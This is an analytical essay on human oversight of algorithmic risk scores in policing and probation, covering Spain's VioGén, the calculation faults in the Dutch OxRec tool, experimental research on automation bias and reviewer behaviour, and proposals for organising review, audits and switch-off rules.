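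The new label may stop officers from telling a woman that she faces no appreciable risk, but it has not moved many women into the higher categories. Before the change, about 85% of active cases had one of the two lowest ratings, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). In October 2025, about 85% of active cases (89,006 of 104,770) were low risk, according to Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

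Under the protocol, officers should check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and relatives, and mark as few questions as possible "don't know". They have up to 72 hours to complete the final assessment. These rules address what went wrong in Hemid's case, but only if officers have time to follow them. A police union had said that in some places one officer handled more than 100 victims. By September 2026 there were 111,166 active and supervised cases (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*).

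Officers make the final decision, but they can only raise a rating, not lower it, even when they find good evidence that it is too high. This rule makes sense if the worst mistake is to leave a woman unprotected.

For some of the most dangerous cases, the software adds a notice recommending that the court obtain a further expert assessment, which could supply the independent judgement that González Escarraman never got. But Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reported for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that in October 2026 the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry is preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from a study of dozens of killings and attempted killings.

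### The faults in OxRec

Dutch probation staff disagreed with their software, OxRec, far more often than Spanish police disagreed with theirs, but the Dutch staff did not notice for about seven years that OxRec was doing the wrong calculation. The probation service has used OxRec since April 2018 to estimate whether suspects and offenders will reoffend. Staff use the result in advice to prosecutors, courts and prisons.

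Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, found these faults in 2025:

| Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| The formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were swapped | Too low for prisoners, too high for others |
| The weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571 | Too low for people with drug problems |
| The software treated everyone as free of severe mental illness | Too low for people with conditions such as psychosis |
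| The weights came from Swedish prisoners of 2001–2009 | Possibly less accurate for Dutch suspects and offenders |

The service had also changed the definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs. In the Swedish research, for example, having a job meant earning money, but Dutch staff also counted voluntary work and looking after children.

The inspectorate calculated scores with and without the faults for all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. For reoffending of any kind, the faults changed the risk category in 21% of combinations. The category was too low in 14% and too high in 7%. For violent reoffending, the faults changed the category in 6%.

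The widely quoted figure of a quarter comes from the inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026). Neither figure is the share of real people OxRec was wrong about, because the simulation gave rare combinations of answers the same weight as common ones. So multiplying a quarter by the roughly 44,000 uses a year doesn't give the number of people affected.

### Why the staff did not notice

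In 2023 and 2024, staff's final judgement matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. They disagreed with it more than 9,000 times a year, so they were not simply copying the score. But staff can disagree with a formula about individuals without discovering that the formula is wrong.

Suppose a probation worker assesses 100 people who each have a 40% chance of reoffending, and OxRec puts the chance at 35%, an error of about the typical size the inspectorate found. She would have to wait two years to see who reoffended. Even then, the number who did would differ from 40 by five or more over a third of the time by chance, so she could not tell that the scores were too low. An error of this size would be obvious across tens of thousands of cases, but the service did not regularly compare scores with outcomes, and it had too few software tests to find the swapped formulas.

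The staff also could not see how much each answer contributed to the score. A worker who knew that OxRec left out psychosis could have taken it into account, but the inspectorate found that staff were not told enough about how the tool worked.

The training gave staff reasons to defer to OxRec. One training podcast described a worker's own judgement as no more reliable than a coin toss. It also suggested that a worker who thought the risk was average when OxRec rated it low could check whether the score was only a point or two below the boundary, and adjust her judgement accordingly. Staff had to justify departing from the score. The software put the score into their report automatically and then immediately prompted them for their final judgement.

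The inspectorate saw a risk here of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, but did not measure the effect. In five interviews, staff said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and that they had to think less because of it, though some stressed that they still had to give full reasons.

The service learned of the first findings in July 2025, corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the pause to an instruction from the ministry, but Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) presents it as the service's own decision. Colleagues were to review one another's advice in the meantime. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs* (2026), the government told parliament that an earlier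 pause was not possible because so many staff had to change how they worked, which suggests that they depended heavily on a tool officially meant only to support them.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong alert or to overlook a problem because no alert appeared. A low VioGén rating risks the second error. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, students did simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that occasionally failed to report an event. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students without one responded to 97% of the same events.

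People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice from an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. They found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A police force that warned its officers about automation bias could therefore lead them to ignore accurate flags.

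Which flags people accept may matter more than how many they accept. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with advice from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants showed no general tendency to favour the algorithm. But in the second experiment, with 904 people, they were more likely to follow negative advice when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence.

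It did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers can improve, although it is unclear how long the improvement would last.

Dutch police officers showed a similar preference for advice they already agreed with. When Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave them recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system, the officers tended to trust and follow those that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. Officers like these might reject a bad recommendation that looked odd, but they would be poor at catching one that matched their prejudices.

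In a larger experiment on whether reviewers stop discrimination, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair. The fairer system led to less gender bias, but the participants' own biases still affected the results. Changing the system therefore did more to reduce discrimination than having a person check it. The experiment did not include police officers, but they have no obvious advantage at spotting discrimination from one case at a time.

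### Does a second opinion make predictions better?

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked more than 500 online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Participants who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone. They also could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been, and seeing the score raised their predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for White ones.

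These participants had only a short description of each defendant, so they had no extra facts to add. Real judges have extra facts, but these don't always help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events.

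In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues found that giving a judge risk scores did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail. They also estimated that following the scores alone would have led to worse decisions, so we can't assume that the software would do better without the person.

### Weighing more than risk

A prediction cannot determine what response is proportionate. A reviewer might reasonably disagree with a recommendation even if the prediction behind it is perfect.

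Virginia gave its judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep those at lowest risk out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who had high scores because young people reoffend more. This leniency undermined the tool if its aim was to prevent crime. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people are less to blame for what they do, and on that view the judges were adding a consideration that the score left out.

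Reviewers can also use their discretion unequally. In 2011 Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges override it. Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the default and impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on similar White defendants with the same moderate score.

Seeing a risk score may make people give less weight to considerations other than risk. Green and Chen tested this in 2021 with 2,140 members of the public. In a simulated bail task, seeing the score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a simulated government loan task, it made them more cautious, which reduced lending by 8.3%. The scores improved participants' predictions, but the change in priorities counteracted the benefit. A sergeant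 who is supposed to weigh a family's privacy against risk may likewise give privacy less weight after seeing a score.

### Reasons and blame

Reviewers often give no reason beyond the score. The judge who refused González Escarraman a restraining order cited VioGén's rating, and Hemid's brother-in-law heard that police would do nothing because her score was low. Only 35% of the women interviewed for Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* had even been told their rating.

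Having a person decide may also make harm harder to trace. The staff may have prevented some of the harm from OxRec's errors, but the Dutch government told parliament that nobody can establish whether those errors changed any advice, because the advice always rested on a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed. If OxRec had decided alone, the service could in principle have reviewed its old cases in bulk, as Michigan's unemployment agency did.

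Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include pilots, who may have only seconds to take over from an autopilot that has usually worked. A sergeant with little time to review a list of 200 people for police visits could be in a similar position. If a visit goes badly, she could be blamed because she signed the list, although she chose neither the software nor the threshold for including people.

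The two European cases fit this argument only partly. González Escarraman's family won a judgment in 2020 against the Spanish state, not the officer who accepted the rating. The Dutch criticism was mainly of the service's management. Reviewers can also use a tool to avoid blame. In a later paper, Albright found that Kentucky judges became more lenient when a recommendation supported leniency, perhaps because it would protect them from blame if the defendant committed another crime. Either way, naming a reviewer does not ensure that the people who chose and maintained the tool will be held accountable for it.

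Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. It argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer doubts about a tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, without showing that the tool works.

The inspectorate thought that OxRec, at first sight, met the AI Act's definition of a banned system because it predicts offending through profiling. It concluded that the ban did not apply because the worker's final assessment did not rest solely on profiling, but in the same report it doubted that the worker's involvement was meaningful enough.

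Green wants agencies to justify a tool before they use it. He does not propose full automation, and removing the reviewer would leave the same flawed tool with even fewer checks. His argument works better against treating a reviewer as a substitute for testing than against having a reviewer at all.

### When reviewers help

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff, who did not know about the fault, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

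Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that Allegheny's staff also reduced a racial disparity. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and White children whose cases were investigated, but with staff making the decisions the gap was 9 points. This is evidence that the staff did more than approve the algorithm's recommendations, though it does not prove that their individual decisions were better.

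Allegheny's staff had just heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could clash with what they knew. OxRec's users lacked this advantage, and its formulas were wrong for everyone, usually by a few points, so no single case looked strange. Reviewers are therefore much more likely to catch an error that affects one person than one built into the system.

Other research suggests that the person's own ability matters a great deal. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when they were not.

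A police reviewer adds the most when they have recent, relevant facts that the software did not have, enough time to consider them, and real freedom to disagree. A reviewer who sees only the score and the records behind it can add much less.

Feedback should help too, but police get less of it than most forecasters. If a flagged man commits no crime, officers can't tell whether the flag was wrong or their visits deterred him, and they have the same problem with patrols. A reviewer who removes him from the list will hear about it if he attacks someone, but will probably never hear about the many harmless people a colleague left on it. Over time, even a conscientious reviewer could learn to approve almost every flag.

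## How should human review be organised?

Careful review takes time, so a police force should work out how much its staff can do before deciding how many people to flag. Researchers have tested few of the arrangements that experts recommend, and hardly any of them with police.

| Arrangement | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Require independent facts before coercion | Base-rate arithmetic and legal principle, but no trials |
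| Have the officer judge before seeing the score | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Show error rates with the score | Experiments, mostly outside policing |
| Give reviewers time, training and authority | Known failures where reviewers lacked them |
| Record reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | Recommended only |
| Audit random samples | Recommended only |
| Offer notice and appeal | Legal principle, but little evidence on results |
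| Allow outside scrutiny | Outsiders have found many of the known faults |
| Set a rule for switching the system off | Recommended only |

### How many flags can a force check?

The tool in the earlier base-rate example flagged 10,700 people, 800 of them correctly. Here is what three different reviewers would do with that list:

| Reviewer | Right flags kept | Wrong flags kept | Precision | Flags overridden |
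|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 95% of everything | 760 | 9,405 | 7.5% | 5% |
| Rejects 75% at random | 200 | 2,475 | 7.5% | 75% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong flags and keeps 90% of right ones | 720 | 1,980 | 27% | 75% |

The last reviewer does very well, removing 7,920 harmless people from the list and only 80 of the people who will be violent. But nearly three quarters of the remaining 2,700 flags are wrong.

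Reviewing the flags takes about 890 hours at five minutes each. Five minutes is barely enough time to read a record, so the reviewer is unlikely to find much information that the software didn't have. At an hour each, the reviews take 10,700 hours, which would occupy nearly seven people for a year if each can spend 1,600 hours on them.

A force with two such reviewers can therefore responsibly issue about 3,200 flags a year for individual review. To get down to that number, it would have to raise the threshold, which would make it miss more of the people who will be violent. If it finds that unacceptable, it can pay for more reviewers, but it should not keep all 10,700 flags and give each one less time.

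Adding a second reviewer as good as the last one in the table would leave 1,044 flags, 62% of them correct. These figures hold only if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they both read the same file.

### Independent facts before coercion

Before officers stop, search or repeatedly visit someone, they should have a fact, not used by the software, that links the person to a crime. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) warns that AI could otherwise replace evidence as the justification for police action. He cites a woman on a road trip across several states in September 2025. An officer who said they were with the FBI pulled her over and told her that her driving pattern had been flagged as suspicious.

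Suppose police look for recent threats of violence, and find them for half of the 800 people who will be violent and for 5% of the 9,900 who won't. If police take coercive action only against people with recent threats, they act against 895 people, of whom 400, or 45%, will be violent. The other 400 people who will be violent would face no coercive action, though police could still offer them help.

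The fact must concern the suspected crime, so a traffic violation used as a pretext would not count. The search for facts should also be unintrusive, for example a call to a witness, because an intrusive search is the kind of police attention that the rule is meant to prevent.

### Judging before seeing the score

Officers who form a view before they see the score are less likely to anchor on it, but they may also ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays of dogs with help from an AI tool. Some saw the tool's findings from the start, and others had to record their own first.

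Radiologists who judged before seeing the tool's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool. Judging first took no extra time. But the tool was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who saw its findings from the start made slightly better diagnoses.

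Other experiments had similarly mixed results. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think for themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that they also relied less on correct advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the most effective designs also tended to annoy people. Busy officers might therefore look for ways around them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which such designs failed to reduce a biased AI's effect on decisions about mental health emergencies.

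Having officers assess a case before they see the software's prediction is probably worthwhile before coercive action, because most flags for rare crimes are wrong. It also gives the police force a record of the officer's view before the software influenced it.

### Showing how often the score is wrong

An officer who sees "high risk" may assume that the person will probably offend, but "about 7 or 8 in 100 people with this flag commit serious violence" is much harder to misread. There is some evidence that such figures affect how people use predictions. *First Impressions* (2026) summarises experiments in which a model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, and in which confidence scores helped people decide when to trust house price estimates.

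The closest test in policing gave discouraging results. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025), 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public chose where to send patrols in eight fictional scenarios. Participants picked a hotspot from investigation notes, saw an AI assistant's choice, and then made a final decision. Some also saw an explanation with a confidence score, as text, graphics or both.

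No type of explanation made participants better at telling when to trust the assistant. The officers chose correctly in about four rounds out of eight, and the public in about three. Officers who got text and graphics together trusted the assistant more but did not make better decisions. Twelve of the other participants said they just accepted the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

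The experiment doesn't show that a plain error rate would fail, because the researchers had decided in advance which hotspots were correct and the explanations contained much more than a confidence score. A force should display an error rate, since doing so takes almost no effort, but should not expect it to make up for a lack of time or facts.

### Why override rates mislead

A low override rate could mean that the reviewer approves everything or that the tool is accurate. If 95% of flags were right, the careful reviewer in the first example would override only about 14% of them. A high rate is no more reliable, because the careful reviewer and the one who rejects flags at random both override 75%, but only the careful reviewer improves the list.

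Override rates also depend on how closely reviewers check each case. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) notes that experts examine high-stakes cases more closely, so they may override more of them even if the tool performs no worse on them. Reviewers may also override the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

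It is more useful to measure what happens when the reviewer and the software disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes:

| Reviewer's first view | Software | Reviewer keeps their view | Reviewer switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Good | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Good |

This requires a record of the reviewer's first view, which is another reason to have officers judge before they see the score. When that first view matches the score, nobody can tell whether the reviewer would have relied on the software.

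It also requires knowing whether the reviewer or the prediction was right, which is difficult when a police visit might have prevented the crime. The force can plant cases with known mistakes, such as a file that contains another man's conviction. *Human review*, the ICO's guidance for organisations in general, suggests a version of this called "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information. The ICO is Britain's data protection regulator. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted mistakes, their true detection rate is probably between two thirds and nine tenths. The force must remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

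Reviewers should give reasons for accepting a flag as well as for rejecting one, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. If only disagreement requires an explanation, as it did for Dutch probation staff, agreeing is less work. Writing reasons may not improve the decision. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, warnings about manipulative chatbot advice reduced the share of people who followed it from 72% to 54%, but there was no detectable benefit when people also had to write a reply. Written reasons would still help an auditor reconstruct the decision.

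### Governing the whole system

Someone who reviews cases one at a time cannot detect a feedback loop. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but software sends 60% of patrols to one of them. A sergeant who checks any of those patrols will find real recent offences in the area's records and have no reason to cancel it. A reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the two areas, preferably using records that police did not create.

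*LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding users of AI to account, makes a similar distinction between reviewing each output and supervising a system's overall behaviour. It warns that individual review turns into "ceremonial sign-off" when reviewers have too much to do. A force therefore needs people whose job is to check the system, and they should have the authority to change the threshold or remove a type of data. Their work would include comparing error rates between racial groups and sending some patrols to randomly chosen places.

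They should also audit random samples of accepted flags, rejected flags and people the software did not flag. The last group is needed to find people the software misses. In the example, 200 of the 89,300 people without a flag will be violent, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them. To measure missed cases, the force would have to check later convictions for the whole group. A small sample can still help auditors find faulty records, or people who were not flagged although their histories closely match those of flagged people. Auditors should see these files without names, because police have no reason to investigate the people in them.

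### Notice, appeal and outside scrutiny

People can correct mistakes in their records only if they know that police used those records. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for police to tell anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision, to give them enough information to challenge it, and to make a named person accountable for each decision. Telling a suspect immediately could ruin an investigation, but a force could set a later date for telling them and require an outside official to approve any extension.

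A small number of appeals would not prove that people were satisfied. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not know about the appeals procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. It recommends checking how accessible the procedure is, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction, and whether a different person re-examines the case.

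The best argument for outside scrutiny is what it has uncovered. Journalists measured the accuracy of Plainfield's forecasts, and inspectors found the swapped formulas in OxRec after staff had used the tool for years. Voluntary openness has achieved less in Britain. Every police chief in England and Wales signed a covenant in 2023 to use AI transparently, but Cardoso argues that they have yet to do so. Jorgensen and colleagues report that, as of 2025, forces had published only two entries under the government's standard for disclosing algorithms. Cardoso wants the new national centre, PoliceAI, to have regulatory powers, and wants the government to fund new tools only if forces show that they are effective, safe and compatible with human rights.

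### Switching the system off

Before officers come to depend on a tool, a force should decide when it would stop using the tool. The ICO recommends setting acceptable error rates in advance and having a manual process to fall back on if the system fails. A force could also sensibly stop if reviewers miss too many planted mistakes, or if a backlog leaves them too little time for each case. It should practise working without the tool so that it can stop quickly, which the Dutch probation service could not do with OxRec.

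### Offering help instead

A flag needs less review if acting on it wrongly would do less harm. Participants at the workshop organised by Jorgensen and colleagues suggested asking "what will help this person not to reoffend?" instead of who will reoffend. The answer might be housing, a job or rehabilitation. A youth service could offer such help to all 10,700 people in the example without spending an hour on each file.

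But if half of them accepted help and each needed ten hours of a caseworker's time, the total would be 53,500 hours, five times as much as the careful review. Those hours would at least go to people who wanted the help. The service would also have to keep its list from becoming a list of targets, as Chicago's did.

### Uses that should not exist

Abolitionists argue that some predictions are wrong to make at all, so improving the review only makes them look respectable. The workshop partly supports this view, although its participants were mostly open to police AI. In 76 worksheets, they rated 13 uses as low, medium or unacceptable risk. Jorgensen and colleagues' table shows that only one use, scoring people's risk of reoffending, was unacceptable to every group that rated it, although they count three as rejected outright. Participants doubted that these scores would prevent reoffending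 and thought that bias was "baked into" them.

They objected to how police would carry out hotspot mapping. They did not want police to base forecasts mainly on arrests or to make more arrests the goal, but they saw value in using the maps to plan work with other public services. When discussing recruitment, they also complained that people propose a human in the loop without explaining how it would work.

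The workshop probably understates opposition to these tools. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge that it did not include people who refuse to work with the police on reform, and that some of the communities most harmed by policing take that position. They say that citing their work to support adopting a technology, or as proof that communities have been consulted, would misuse it.

The argument for abolishing predictive policing is strongest where it scores people with no known link to a crime. If police must have independent facts before they use coercion, those facts justify the action and the score adds little. Without that requirement, most of the people they act against will be harmless, even after a very good review. A force could use the score only to decide whom to investigate first, but it would still be investigating thousands of people because of a statistical resemblance.

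The case for abolishing risk scores is weaker where police have to make a decision anyway, such as how much protection to give a woman who has reported abuse. Without a score, an officer would have to estimate the danger alone. Two groups at the workshop rejected tools that predict who will become a victim, and three accepted them under conditions.
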